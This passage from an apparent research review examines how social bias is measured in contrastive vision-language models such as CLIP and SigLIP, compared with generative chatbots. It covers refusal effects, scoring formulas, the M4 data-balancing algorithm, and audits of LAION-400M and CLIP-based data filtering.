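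Discarding refusals can also bias the remaining answers. Suppose that, without refusals, a model would call 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men nurses, and everyone else doctors. If safety training blocks only 50 of the 60 "nurse" answers for women, the remaining answers call 10 women nurses and 40 women doctors. A researcher would then report that the model calls 20% of women and 40% of men nurses, which reverses the direction of the original gap.

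Refusals also matter to the people who receive them. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) asked six generative models the same questions about pictures of people from five ethnic groups. Refusal rates ranged from 0 to 64.7% across groups, with the highest rate coming from Phi-3.5-Vision on questions about Asian people, which the other models answered normally. The pictures were synthetic, but two models still refused unevenly when the researchers switched to real photographs from FairFace.

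*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that text models refused more often for historically marginalised groups, such as transgender people, than for men or women in general. *Hearsay* (2026) tested medical prompts that promised an image but contained none, so the right response was to decline. In the dermatology prompts, whether Claude declined or invented a diagnosis depended heavily on how the prompt described the patient (Cramér's V = 0.92, where 0 means no association and 1 means a complete one).

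CLIP can't refuse requests, so it can't treat people unequally by refusing some and not others. This makes it easier to test, but researchers can't use it to study unequal refusals. Counting refusals in a generative model takes repeated trials because the model may not respond the same way each time. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) reports that Gemini's refusals were mostly consistent across repeated requests, while GPT's were less so.

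### Asking about something else

Hirota and colleagues avoided the refusals by presenting a FairFace photograph as a picture of the user and asking for something unrelated to it, as described earlier. They asked for stories, explanations of 120 terms from subjects such as physics and music, and answers to university-level exam questions. Refusals fell to zero in all five models in the table.

A language model, Qwen3-32B, still had to extract each character's job, education and personality from the stories and judge which explanations were more technical. It agreed with people on 97 of 100 pairs of explanations. When two other language models read the same stories, their bias scores correlated with Qwen's at 0.96 or higher. Relying on Qwen doesn't seem to have weakened the measurements much here, but it added work. There were 12,000 explanations alone per demographic group for each model tested.

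To score the results, the researchers measured how far each group's share departs from an equal one. With $m$ groups and $P_i$ for the share of, say, all fictional mechanics that appear in stories for group $i$, the score is

$$100\times\frac{\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|P_i-\tfrac1m\right|}{1-\tfrac1m}.$$

If 70% of the mechanics appear in stories for male users and 30% in stories for female users, the score is 40. The table shows scores averaged over gender and race for 16 open-weight and 4 commercial models.

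| Task | Open-weight models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 29.29 | 18.99 |
| Explanations | 4.71 | 4.49 |
| Exam questions | 1.66 | 0.90 |

All 20 models gave different results for different groups. GPT-5 had some of the lowest scores, but its stories still scored 14.53 for gender and 16.80 for race. Scores on different tasks were only weakly correlated, with correlations from −0.11 to 0.21. Among the open-weight models, larger ones had more racial bias in their stories, but size had little relation to gender bias there.

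Hirota and colleagues conclude that bias grows as tasks become more open-ended. Part of this pattern may come from the formula, which tends to give even an unbiased model a score above zero. Suppose the photograph has no effect on a model's stories, and ten of them happen to be about plumbers. Those ten will seldom split evenly between male and female users, and the expected score is about 25. A job that appears only once always scores 100 for gender. Unless the calculation leaves out rare jobs, a model whose stories include a wider range of jobs will look more biased. A researcher could estimate the score expected by chance by randomly shuffling the users' gender labels and recomputing it.

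### Settings that change the conclusion

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues wrote that definitions of bias can give contradictory results under different set-ups, citing a study of text generation, *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2022). In that study, the researchers had GPT-2 and GPT-3 complete sentences about different groups. They used software to rate the completions for qualities such as toxicity, then divided one group's average rating by the other's.

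Almost every setting affected the result. When GPT-2 wrote 10 tokens per prompt, its text about women was 1.07 times as toxic as its text about men, but at 50 tokens the ratio was 1.43. A different set of prompts raised the 10-token ratio to 1.27. At 10 tokens, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 made the text about men more toxic than the text about women. For one set of GPT-3 completions, one toxicity program gave a ratio of 1.83 and another gave 0.85, so the choice of program changed which group's text was rated more toxic.

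The programs also rated some sentences as toxic for the wrong reason. One completion described a bride as the victim of a violent crime, which is disturbing but doesn't insult brides. Akyürek and colleagues recommend reporting results for several prompts, settings and rating tools side by side, and having people check a sample.

Text models tested in 2026 have problems similar to those of GPT-2 and GPT-3. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked three small models the same 360 questions in multiple-choice, rating-scale and free-text formats. Mistral-7B was the most biased of the three in multiple choice and the least biased in free text. One reason is that a model can avoid the question in free text, which lowers its measured bias whether or not the underlying association is weaker. On the rating scales, strong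 answers for and against a stereotype partly cancelled out, so an average near zero could hide both.

*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 statements expressing stereotypes, using five wordings with the same meaning. The answer changed at least once in 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement. Some answers would have changed even without rewording. In a smaller comparison, three different wordings changed 10.5% of the answers, while repeating one wording three times at temperature zero changed 6.3%. Recasting the same statements as four kinds of test also changed how the models ranked, with nine of the 28 possible pairs swapping places in at least one test.

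Gan and colleagues also found a remedy that requires no additional answers. With 200 answers per model, a test that used a single prompt template differed from the average over all their templates by 10.63 percentage points. Spreading the 200 answers at random over many templates reduced the error to 1.86 points.

Format doesn't always matter this much. *Melange* reports that changing which letter stood for which answer moved Qwen3-VL-8B's fairness score by only 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the edited-face tests described earlier, Chen and colleagues found that asking for a short explanation along with the answer letter left the overall distribution of answers largely unchanged.

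The experiments with templates showed that CLIP's results are also sensitive to wording. Its advantage is that checking this sensitivity takes little compute. Testing 20 templates on 3,710 categories takes 74,200 runs of the text encoder, and the photographs need no further processing.

### Scoring a chatbot on fixed answers

A researcher who has a chatbot's weights can test it on a fixed list of answers, as with CLIP, by multiplying the probabilities of each answer's tokens to find how likely the chatbot was to write that answer. The comparison so far has therefore been a little unfair to generative models, because it gave CLIP a fixed list of labels but let chatbots write whatever they like.

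Scoring each label by the probability a generative model gives it requires no sampling and no second model to read the output. It can also detect differences that sampling would miss. If "nurse" has a probability of 2% for photographs of women and 1% for photographs of men, the difference is twofold, but 100 sampled answers for each group would include "nurse" about twice for women and once for men, too few to show the difference reliably. The method also works when the model would probably refuse to answer, because "nurse" still has a probability when the most probable reply begins with an apology.

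Scoring labels with a generative model can also take little computation. One run of the network gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so 1,000 runs would score every single-token label on 1,000 photographs. Longer labels need extra computation for each photograph, since the network must process the label in the context of the image. CLIP needs less computation for these labels because its text encoder processes a label such as "electrical engineer" only once for all photographs.

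Access is the main obstacle. Gan and colleagues could run such checks on only the two open models among their eight. Even with access, the probabilities aren't perfectly repeatable, because *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the rounding differences affect them too. The method also doesn't work for image generators that don't produce pictures from a list of tokens with probabilities, such as Stable Diffusion.

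An answer in a fixed format may also differ from the one the model would normally give. When Gan and colleagues required a fixed format, the answer matched the model's answer in the original format in only 61.2% of cases. In another test, they asked for both a choice and an explanation, and the two conflicted in 34.2% of responses. Usually the choice fitted the stereotype but the explanation didn't endorse it. A user who reads the explanation might get a different impression than a researcher who counts the choices.

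### What an easy score leaves out

CLIP's similarities are also hard to translate into anything a person would experience. If 80 of 100 generated pictures of nurses show women, anyone can understand the result. A difference of 0.01 in cosine similarity might change thousands of labels or none, depending on the competing labels and the temperature. SigLIP outputs probabilities, but they aren't calibrated. Getting a score for every label is useful, but a score alone doesn't show whether the model has learned a strong association or would have scored any word about the same.

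Researchers also risk studying what is easy to score. Of the three tasks Hirota and colleagues used, exam questions are the easiest to mark, because the answer is a letter that a program can check, and they showed the least bias. Stories are the hardest to mark and showed the most bias, even if the formula exaggerates the difference. A group that tested only exam questions would have got precise results but missed most of what the other tasks found. Merzlyakova and colleagues likewise note that the formats closest to everyday use are harder to analyse systematically.

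Contrastive models make it easy to measure how strongly a model links "nurse" with women, so researchers may measure that repeatedly and neglect questions that can't be studied with these models. For example, researchers can't use CLIP to study how a chatbot changes its explanation of physics for a user who looks female, because CLIP doesn't generate text.

### Looking inside the model

CLIP's structure also helps researchers look for where in the network a bias arises. Its image encoder is a transformer, a network whose layers contain many attention heads. These small units combine information from different parts of the image. The final embedding is a sum of contributions from the heads and other components. Each contribution lies in the same space as the text embeddings, so a researcher can compare a single head's output with the text embedding of "woman" or "nurse".

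In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) tested one CLIP model with 384 attention heads on 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. The model labelled 78.2% of the female doctors and 39.4% of the male doctors as nurses. The researchers looked for heads whose output resembled words for gender. They then replaced each of those heads' output with its average over all the photographs, which removes the head's information about any particular image.

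Doing this to four heads lowered the association between gender and predicted occupation (Cramér's V) from 0.381 to 0.362, and accuracy rose slightly. Randomly chosen heads from the same layers didn't have this effect. The same method worked less well for age, perhaps because the model spreads information about age over more heads.

A reduction of 5% leaves nearly all of the bias unexplained. Yasser and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of circularity, because they chose their selection thresholds by trying 2,400 combinations and keeping the one that reduced the bias score most without lowering accuracy. They did no such search for the random heads, so the comparison favours the four chosen heads. Selecting the heads on half of the photographs and testing them on the other half would be a fairer check.

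In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (November 2026), Alam is more sceptical about locating bias, but the paper examines two text-only language models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It tests a method that prompts a model with questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. An answer counts as unfair if the model picks a group and as fair if it declines. The method then identifies heads that are more active in the unfair answers.

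The heads did not track the length of the answer, although they seemed to at first, since refusals tend to be long and choices short. In Qwen, their scores had a correlation of −0.95 with scores based on length alone. But after Alam changed the prompts so that length and fairness no longer went together, length explained only 1% of the variation among very short answers. In those answers, however, "unfair" almost always coincided with naming a group, so the scores couldn't show which of the two the heads responded to.

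Switching off the supposed bias heads didn't make either model fairer. The one apparent success was a drop of 12.7 percentage points in Llama's unfair answers, but 31% of its output also became unclassifiable. A researcher who looks only at the bias score can mistake damaged text for fair text.

Alam concludes only that this procedure hasn't located bias inside a model, not that it can't be done. Some of the faults come from working with generated text, and the suggested fixes include measuring the probabilities of fixed answers. The CLIP experiment avoids these problems because its labels are fixed and no answer can be longer than another. Its own difficulty is that a head that responds to gender isn't necessarily biased, since the model needs some gender information to tell "father" from "mother".

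### Which advantages belong to the model

The table sorts the six advantages by what they depend on.

| Advantage of contrastive models | Depends on | Can a generative model match it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable scores | access | very nearly, if the researcher runs the model |
| A score for every label | access | yes for text models, not for Stable Diffusion |
| No sampling | access and task | yes, with the probabilities of fixed answers |
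| No second model to read the output | task | yes, if the answers are fixed |
| No refusals | training and task | yes, with fixed answers or unrelated tasks |
| Reusable embeddings | separate encoders | only in part |

Only the last advantage comes from the model's design. A matching model that processed the image and text together would lack it, regardless of training. The refusals come largely from safety training, but a company that built a photo search on CLIP could also add a filter that blocked words like "terrorist". Its customers would then get refusals too, even though CLIP still scored everything.

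CLIP has all six advantages over a hosted chatbot that answers in free text, but its main advantage over an open-weight chatbot with a fixed list of answers is that it needs less computation. That may have been reason enough for Alabdulmohsin and colleagues to use contrastive models, since they had more than 150 models to train and test. Scoring 150 contrastive models on 1,000 photographs and 3,710 categories would take 706,500 encoder runs. Girrbach and colleagues generated more pictures than that to test two versions of Stable Diffusion.

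## Tracing bias to the training data

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained so many models to find out where the bias comes from. A test score can show that CLIP associates "pilot" more strongly with men, but not whether it learned this from photographs of pilots, from other pictures of men with machines, or because of the training method. Researchers can investigate this by changing the training data, training a new model and comparing it with the old one. It takes less compute to look for statistical links between bias and training data in models that other people have already trained. This covers far more models, but a link can have several explanations.

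### How M4 balances a dataset

For their experiments, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues wrote an algorithm called M4 (Multi-Modal Moment Matching) that selects which training images to keep. It is designed to give each group its target share of the data and to make each listed occupation equally common in every group.

Suppose a dataset has photographs of 60 men and 40 women, including 18 male pilots and 4 female ones, and the target is equal numbers of men and women. Keeping all the women, 4 of the male pilots and 36 of the other men removes both kinds of bias:

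| | Pilots | Others | Share who are pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, before | 18 | 42 | 30% |
| Women, before | 4 | 36 | 10% |
| Men, after | 4 | 36 | 10% |
| Women, after | 4 | 36 | 10% |

This keeps 80 of the 100 photographs. No larger selection would work, because there are only 40 women, 4 of them pilots, to match. All 20 discarded photographs are of men, including 14 of the 18 photographs of male pilots.

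M4 gives each image a weight $q$ between 0 and 1, which is the probability of keeping it. As before, $s_k$ is 1 if the image shows someone from group $k$, $\pi_k$ is that group's target share, and $y_r$ is 1 if label $r$ applies. The weights should satisfy two constraints for every group and label, within small tolerances $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_D$:

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)]\right|\le\epsilon_R,\qquad \left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r]\right|\le\epsilon_D.$$

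If the group is men and the target is one half, $s_k-\pi_k$ is 0.5 for a man and −0.5 for a woman. The left-hand average is zero when the kept images show equal numbers of men and women. The right-hand average counts only pilots and is zero when half the kept pilots are men. With every weight at 1, the averages in the example are 0.10 and 0.07. Both fall to zero if the weights are 1 for women, 4/18 (0.22) for male pilots and 36/42 (0.86) for other men.

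Many sets of weights can satisfy the constraints, so M4 looks for the one that minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[u\,(q-\eta)^2\big]+V\cdot(\text{total violation of the constraints}),$$

where $\eta$ is the share of the data to keep and the weights must average $\eta$. The number $u$ lets a user protect valuable examples, and $V$ sets how heavily violations count. Violations are penalised instead of forbidden because a long list of constraints may be impossible to satisfy in full. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues kept the largest share that still allowed the constraints to hold, which was 90% of their data.

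Solving this for billions of images at once would be impractical, so M4 goes through them one at a time and keeps a running penalty for each constraint. When every example has the same value $u=1$, the weight comes down to

$$q=\min\{Q,\ \max\{0,\ \eta-\mu-v\cdot a\}\}.$$

The list $a$ records how the image would affect each constraint, $v$ holds the current penalties, $\mu$ keeps the average weight at $\eta$, and $Q$ is the largest weight allowed. If too many images of male pilots have been kept, the matching penalties rise and the next image of a male pilot gets a lower weight. Once the penalties settle, the formula gives a weight to any new image.

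M4 can balance data only for attributes that someone has labelled. The researchers removed the correlations between gender and occupation for all combinations of image and caption labels. They explain why with an invented set of eight images. If a label counts as present whenever it is detected in either the image or the caption, it applies to half the people in a group and half of those outside it, so the data looks balanced. But the labels from the images alone apply to two of the four group members and nobody else, so an image encoder could still learn to associate the label with the group.

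### Experiments with balanced data

The researchers prepared three versions of the English part of WebLI, a large collection of images and texts from the web. They left the first unchanged. In the second, they balanced gender and removed its correlation with occupations. In the third, they also removed the correlation between gender and about 40 "proxies" suggested by a language model, such as briefcases, tools and helmets, which might link gender to an occupation indirectly.

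The experiments covered more than 150 CLIP models, each trained on one billion image-text pairs, with two model sizes, two embedding lengths and three random seeds per setting. Training had two stages, so a model could start on the original data and switch to balanced data, or the reverse. The first stage took up 0%, 10% or 90% of the training.

Representation bias, here the tendency to prefer "man" to "woman" for images in general, depended on the data used last in training, even if this was only the final 10%. Association bias between gender and occupations changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that time came early or late. A developer can therefore correct a general preference for "man" with a short final round of balanced training, but removing occupational stereotypes takes balanced data from the start. The general preference for "man" can also return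 quickly, since models that switched back to the original data for the last 10% of training regained much of their representation bias.

One possible reason is that a general preference for "man" requires only a small shift in the positions of two words in the embedding space, while an occupational stereotype involves many separate links between people, clothes, objects and words.

The proxies reduced representation bias further, particularly in models with long embeddings and more training, but association bias was worse than when the data was balanced without them. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think the extra constraints conflicted with the original ones. Keeping less than 90% of the data might ease that conflict, but it would leave fewer training examples. Nobody can list every proxy, and the researchers warn that balancing an incomplete list can strengthen the remaining links between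 gender and occupation.

### The effect on quality

Balanced data made the CLIP models better at classifying images on average but worse at retrieval. The researchers traced this to the number of people in the data. M4 dropped only about 10% of the examples, but the number of adults that an object detector found fell by around 25%. Few images in ImageNet, the classification test, are labelled as people, whereas about 40% of those in COCO, the retrieval test, have captions that mention them. (The true figure is probably a little lower. The keyword search also caught a cat that "grooms itself" and, through the letters "mom", a dog and a cat sharing "a moment".)

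To check this explanation, the researchers removed images and texts about people at random, without balancing the data. As before, classification improved and retrieval got worse. Replacing gendered words in the captions with neutral ones, such as "person" for "female", kept these examples in the data and largely avoided the effect on quality.

Models trained on balanced data saw both weaker correlations and fewer people than the others, so the bias results don't separate the two effects. Measuring bias in this check's models, which were trained on data with people randomly dropped, would show how much of the improvement came from weakening the correlations.

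The researchers then trained two SigLIP models on 10 billion examples each, one with balancing and proxies and one without. Both used data filtered to remove pairs whose image and text matched poorly. The table shows the largest gender gap for any occupation, in percentage points.

| Test photographs | Original data | Balanced data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 | 23% |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 | 12% |
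| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 | 28% |

This time there was no sign of a serious loss of quality. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the share of COCO photographs with a correct caption among the top five rose from 86.0% to 87.1%. With only one model per condition, gains this small could be chance.

Most of the bias remained, however. On FairFace, the balanced model still chose the same gender in about 65% of man-woman pairs for its most biased occupation, compared with 69% without balancing. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing is useful but not enough to make a model behave fairly.

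### SigLIP 2

Google DeepMind later used the same filtering for a public release. Tschannen and colleagues applied it to the training data of SigLIP 2, targeting both gender representation and associations between gender and occupation. They published figures for representation bias only:

| Model size (image encoder) | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 86 million parameters | 35.6% | 19.4% |
| 303 million | 35.5% | 7.3% |
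| 400 million | 33.3% | 7.4% |

These reductions are large, but SigLIP 2 also added the training tasks described earlier and data in many languages. The multilingual data is unlikely to explain the drop, because an earlier multilingual version of SigLIP had a representation bias of 37.3%, compared with 7.2% for a SigLIP 2 model of the same size. The new training tasks are harder to rule out. The filter is the most plausible cause, given M4's results in the controlled experiments, but testing this properly would require training a SigLIP 2 model without it.

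The smallest model in the table improved much less than the others. Tschannen and colleagues observe that larger models tend to have less representation bias, but size made little difference in the original SigLIP. The small models' extra final stage may also have contributed. After the main 40 billion examples, they trained on another 4 billion, which a larger model helped select for their value in learning. This selection may have upset the balance between men and women. If representation bias depends on the last data seen, this stage, about 9% of training, could have brought some of it back. Measuring the small models' bias before and after the stage would show whether it did.

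In an outside audit, *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tested four multilingual contrastive models for other kinds of bias in ten languages. SigLIP 2 had smaller differences between groups on words for agency (such as being assertive) and communion (such as being warm). But it kept the associations with crime found in English, and they were stronger in Xhosa, which has few captions in the training data. It also carried English gender stereotypes into languages without grammatical gender.

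M4 may have missed the crime associations because SigLIP 2's developers used it for gender and occupations. The open vocabulary problem also arises in training, because a filter can weaken only the associations that someone has listed.

### Comparing 131 finished models

Most groups can't train 150 models, but they can download existing ones. Ghate and colleagues collected 131 CLIP-type models, which ranged from 102 million to 5 billion parameters and covered 55 architectures and 26 training datasets. They ran 26 embedding association tests on each model, for 3,406 results in total. The tests covered links between pleasantness and race, gender or age. For comparison, they also covered flowers and insects, and musical instruments and weapons.

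They then fitted a regression, which estimates the contribution of each factor while holding the others constant:

$$d=\beta_0+\beta_1\log(\text{parameters})+\beta_2\,\text{architecture}+\beta_3\,\text{dataset}+\beta_4\log(\text{dataset size})+\dots$$

Here $d$ is the effect size from the tests, and the dots stand for adjustments for the type of test and random error. Only the choice of dataset had a statistically significant effect. The reference point was CC12M, a dataset of 12 million image-text pairs whose creators replaced people's names with a generic word for "person". Models trained on DFN, a dataset whose pairs were selected by a neural network to improve performance, had effect sizes 0.608 higher. Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering for quality tends to increase bias.

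The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the number of models suggests. Seven other datasets had significant coefficients, all between 0.31 and 0.40. MetaCLIP, which its creators also curated for quality, had the lowest of these, while LAION, a less selective collection, had 0.333. DFN is therefore the main outlier. CC12M is also an unusual reference point because it is small, and a model trained on little data may have weaker associations of every kind.

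The regression also pools social and non-social tests. Roughly a third of the tests concern flowers, insects, instruments and weapons, and a model that has learned more about the world should associate flowers with pleasantness more than insects. In these non-social tests, effect sizes rose with a model's accuracy on a set of 35 standard tasks, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.82. For gender, the correlation was negative in two of the four combinations of images and text. A better dataset could therefore raise the pooled score without increasing social bias. Repeating the regression on the race, gender and age tests alone would show whether this happened.

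The same results can test the second premise of the 2024 argument, that contrastive models have strong social biases. Ghate and colleagues found the association expected from research on people in 78.86% of the results, and an effect size of at least 0.2 in 70.23%. These figures include the non-social results for flowers and weapons. If all of those met both criteria, only about 69% of the social results were in the expected direction, and about 57% had an effect size of at least 0.2.

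The associations with social groups were weaker and more variable than those with flowers and insects, and some were reversed, as with age in pictures. A reversed association is still a bias, so counting only associations in the expected direction understates how often the models distinguish between groups.

The premise holds well for gender and occupation, as the SigLIP gaps above show. It is less certain as a general claim about race, age and pleasantness, because the direction of the bias varies with the test and the model.

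### Counting people in LAION-400M

Knowing which dataset a model trained on does little to explain the model's bias. Girrbach and colleagues examined the contents of LAION-400M, the training set for several public CLIP models. They used a detection program to draw about 277 million boxes around people, then discarded the smallest boxes, in which gender was hard to see. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

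They could not check that many boxes by hand, so they trained a SigLIP classifier on 100,000 boxes with gender labels from the three generative models mentioned earlier and applied it to the rest. The classifier matched the labels on 97.2% of held-out examples. In a sample of 648 images checked by two people, it never confused men with women, though it sometimes chose a gender where the people chose "unclear" or "mixed". Labels for race were less certain, and the two people agreed with each other only slightly more than with the classifier.

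Men appeared in about 42% of the boxes and women in 35%. White people made up about 28%, four times as many as the next largest group, and the classifier marked more than half the boxes as unclear for race. The researchers also searched the captions for 63 words related to crime and compared the people in those images with the dataset as a whole:

| Group | Change in share of images with crime words |
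|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Girrbach and colleagues think this result confirms OpenAI's earlier experiments with FairFace. It matches them for gender but less well for race, since OpenAI found the highest rate of crime-related labels for white faces. OpenAI used different training data and a list of labels that may have skewed its result, so the mismatch doesn't show that the counts are wrong. But without further evidence, we can't use counts from one dataset to explain a model trained on another.

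### Predicting a model's bias from the counts

For the linear fits mentioned earlier, the researchers used these counts to calculate each social category's share of women among images that showed people of only one gender. They then used that share to predict how strongly a model linked the category's word with women. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in this link across words that the line accounts for.

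| Model | Test images | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | artificial faces | 0.57 |
| CLIP | photographs from PHASE | 0.64 |
| CLIP | photographs from LAION-400M | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | generated by the model | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | generated by the model | 0.63 |

The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. Curved lines improved the fit by only one to three percentage points, so a straight line captures most of what the counts can predict. The researchers could not reach a conclusion about race because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

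$R^2$ measures how well a straight line relates bias in the data to bias in the model, not how much bias there is, so an $R^2$ of 0.64 doesn't mean that 64% of the bias comes from the data. Suppose women make up 30%, 50% and 70% of the training images for three occupations, and a model generates women 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. A straight line fits perfectly, so $R^2$ is 1, although the model has doubled every departure from an even split. $R^2$ would also be 1 if the model halved those departures, or if it shifted every occupation toward men by the same amount. Detecting amplification requires the slope of the line and a common scale for both axes. The Stable Diffusion results have a common scale because both quantities are shares of women.

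The labels could also inflate the fit. The SigLIP classifier sometimes inferred gender from clothing when a person was mostly hidden. If it labels mostly hidden nurses as women because of a stereotype, the counts will contain the same stereotype they are meant to explain in CLIP. Restricting the fit to people whose faces are visible would show how much this matters.

### Do larger datasets reduce bias?

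Ghate and colleagues report that in Berg and colleagues' comparison of nine CLIP models, those trained on larger datasets tended to be less biased. Ghate and colleagues' own study of 131 models found no significant effect of dataset size. The nine models also differed in other ways, and in such a small comparison, an effect of dataset content could easily look like an effect of size.

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) makes a fairer comparison by keeping the architecture the same. It compares pairs of OpenCLIP models, with one model in each pair trained on LAION-400M and the other on the English part of LAION's two-billion-pair collection. Girrbach and colleagues cite related work by Birhane and colleagues (2024), who found that the larger dataset could amplify stereotypes such as labelling Black and Latino men as criminals.

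*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compares the same two datasets using a small and a large encoder. It reports that every measure of bias got worse with more data, but its own figures are more mixed. The table shows the skew in crime-related labels, the relative gap between groups. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminals, the skew is 0.50.

| Encoder and test photographs | Gender, 400M pairs | Gender, 2B pairs | Race, 400M pairs | Race, 2B pairs |
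|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, FairFace | 0.45 | 1.07 | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Large, FairFace | 2.18 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 4.02 |
| Small, PATA | 1.86 | 1.98 | 0.69 | 1.34 |
| Large, PATA | 3.10 | 1.24 | 2.18 | 4.64 |

Six of these eight comparisons got worse. When the agency and communion measures are included, 14 of 24 got worse and 10 improved, close to an even split. Relative gaps also become unstable when a label is rare. The large models gave crime-related labels to only about 3% of the FairFace photographs, an average of about 47 per race, so a few photographs can change the ratio considerably.

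Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that the source of the data matters more than its size. Switching from OpenAI's private data to LAION-400M greatly changed gender skew in the FairFace crime test, but the direction depended on the encoder. Skew rose from 0.23 to 2.18 with the large encoder and fell from 1.19 to 0.45 with the small one. The researchers write in their abstract that LAION improved gender fairness, but in their results section that LAION models were more gender-biased. These results support the claim that data source matters, but they don't show that either source is consistently less biased.

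In controlled experiments, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that more training examples did little to reduce representation bias, and that association bias rose with longer training on the original data. Later SigLIP experiments with up to 100 billion examples showed no reduction in either kind of bias.

Counts from LAION-400M suggest that collecting more data may not reduce bias. If 90% of the images captioned "nurse" show women, collecting five times as many from the same sources will leave the figure near 90%, and the model may learn that proportion more accurately. Dataset size could still appear to help or harm in comparisons of public datasets, because larger ones often come from different sources or use looser filters.

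### What the counts imply for balancing

The data seems to matter less in the experiments than in the counts. The linear fits account for 57–71% of the variation in CLIP's gender bias between words, whereas balancing the data reduced SigLIP's largest gap by only 12–28%. Part of the difference comes from the units, because the first range is a share of variation and the second is a reduction in the size of a gap.

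If the fitted line describes a purely causal effect, rebalancing LAION-400M so that every word appears equally often with women would remove the variation that the line explains. With an $R^2$ of 0.64, 36% of the variance would remain. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the typical spread between words would fall to $\sqrt{0.36}$, or 60%, of its original size, a reduction of 40%, not 64%. For an $R^2$ of 0.57 or 0.71, the reduction would be 34% or 46%, respectively.

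That is much closer to what balancing achieved. The comparison is rough because one figure is the spread across thousands of words and the other is the largest gap for any occupation, and they come from different models trained on different data. The balanced SigLIP model also used proxies, which had weakened the effect on association bias in the CLIP experiments. Labelling errors may account for some of the remaining difference, since M4 can't remove a correlation that its labels miss.

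A direct test would combine the two approaches by using the LAION-400M labels to balance that dataset, training CLIP on the result, and checking whether each word's bias changes as the line predicts. The model wouldn't have to be large. A typical training run in the 2024 experiments took 1.3 days on 64 of Google's older AI chips.

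## Whether the findings hold for other systems

Training runs like these are worth doing mainly if the results matter outside the contrastive model. The fourth premise of the 2024 argument was that contrastive models are in wide and growing use, and the fifth was that their biases can appear downstream. Wide use is easy to confirm, but downstream bias is harder to establish because it depends on what developers do with the model afterwards.

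### Where contrastive models are in use

Image search needs images and texts in one embedding space, which contrastive training provides. A model trained only to write captions doesn't align its image embeddings with text, so it is less useful for search. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), a paper on vision models trained on industry-scale data, prefers CLIP-style training to captioning partly for this reason.

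Several open-weight chatbots use an image encoder from a contrastive model. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) lists SigLIP 2 as the encoder in Molmo2, and *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) reports that Gemma and Qwen models also use SigLIP 2 encoders. SigLIP 2's performance is a good reason to choose it. When Yang and colleagues paired 70 encoders with three language models, the nine best combinations all used a version of SigLIP 2.

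However, some newer designs drop contrastive training or combine it with other objectives. Gemma-4-12B has no separate image encoder. It multiplies patches of raw pixels by a single matrix and passes the results to the language model. It still came first among 18 open-weight models on two of the tests in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) proposes training an image encoder only by having it generate text. *OpenVision 3* (2026) keeps a contrastive loss but adds captioning and image reconstruction, so that one encoder can be used for both understanding and generating images. If designs without contrastive training spread, fewer chatbots will contain the kind of encoder that bias researchers have studied most.

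Medical researchers also build on CLIP. The retinal models in *Scientific Domain Knowledge Improves Vision-Language Fundus Models* (2026) started from OpenAI's CLIP weights and were then trained for 50 passes through a medical dataset. This is evidence that researchers use CLIP, but it doesn't show that clinics do.

Developers also use CLIP to filter training data for other models, discarding image-text pairs with low similarity. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) tested a more elaborate selection method and found that it didn't beat plain CLIP similarity. The effect of such a filter depends on its threshold. The filter in *SD-MAR* (2026) removed only 6 of 6,001 pairs, whereas the filters used to build the large web datasets discard most of the pairs they receive.

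### Whose pictures pass the filter

When CLIP is used to filter training data, it has some influence over models that have no CLIP component. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined whose pictures this filtering removes. They took 12.8 million image-text pairs from CommonPool, a collection scraped from the web, and kept the 30% that an OpenAI CLIP model scored highest. The creators of DataComp, a public training dataset, had used the same threshold. The researchers then used Amazon's face-analysis software to estimate the gender of the person in about 11,000 images that showed a single face.

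These included 42.1% more images of men than of women before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. That is a modest rise in men's share, from about 59% to 62%. The filter kept roughly 29% of the images of men and 25% of the images of women.

Hong and colleagues repeated the test with a second grouping method, which compared each image's CLIP embedding with those of faces whose gender was known. The filter kept 847 of 3,070 images in the male group and 608 of 2,444 in the female group, so the surplus of men grew from 26% to 39%. This result is in the same direction as the first, but the check isn't fully independent because CLIP did both the filtering and the grouping.

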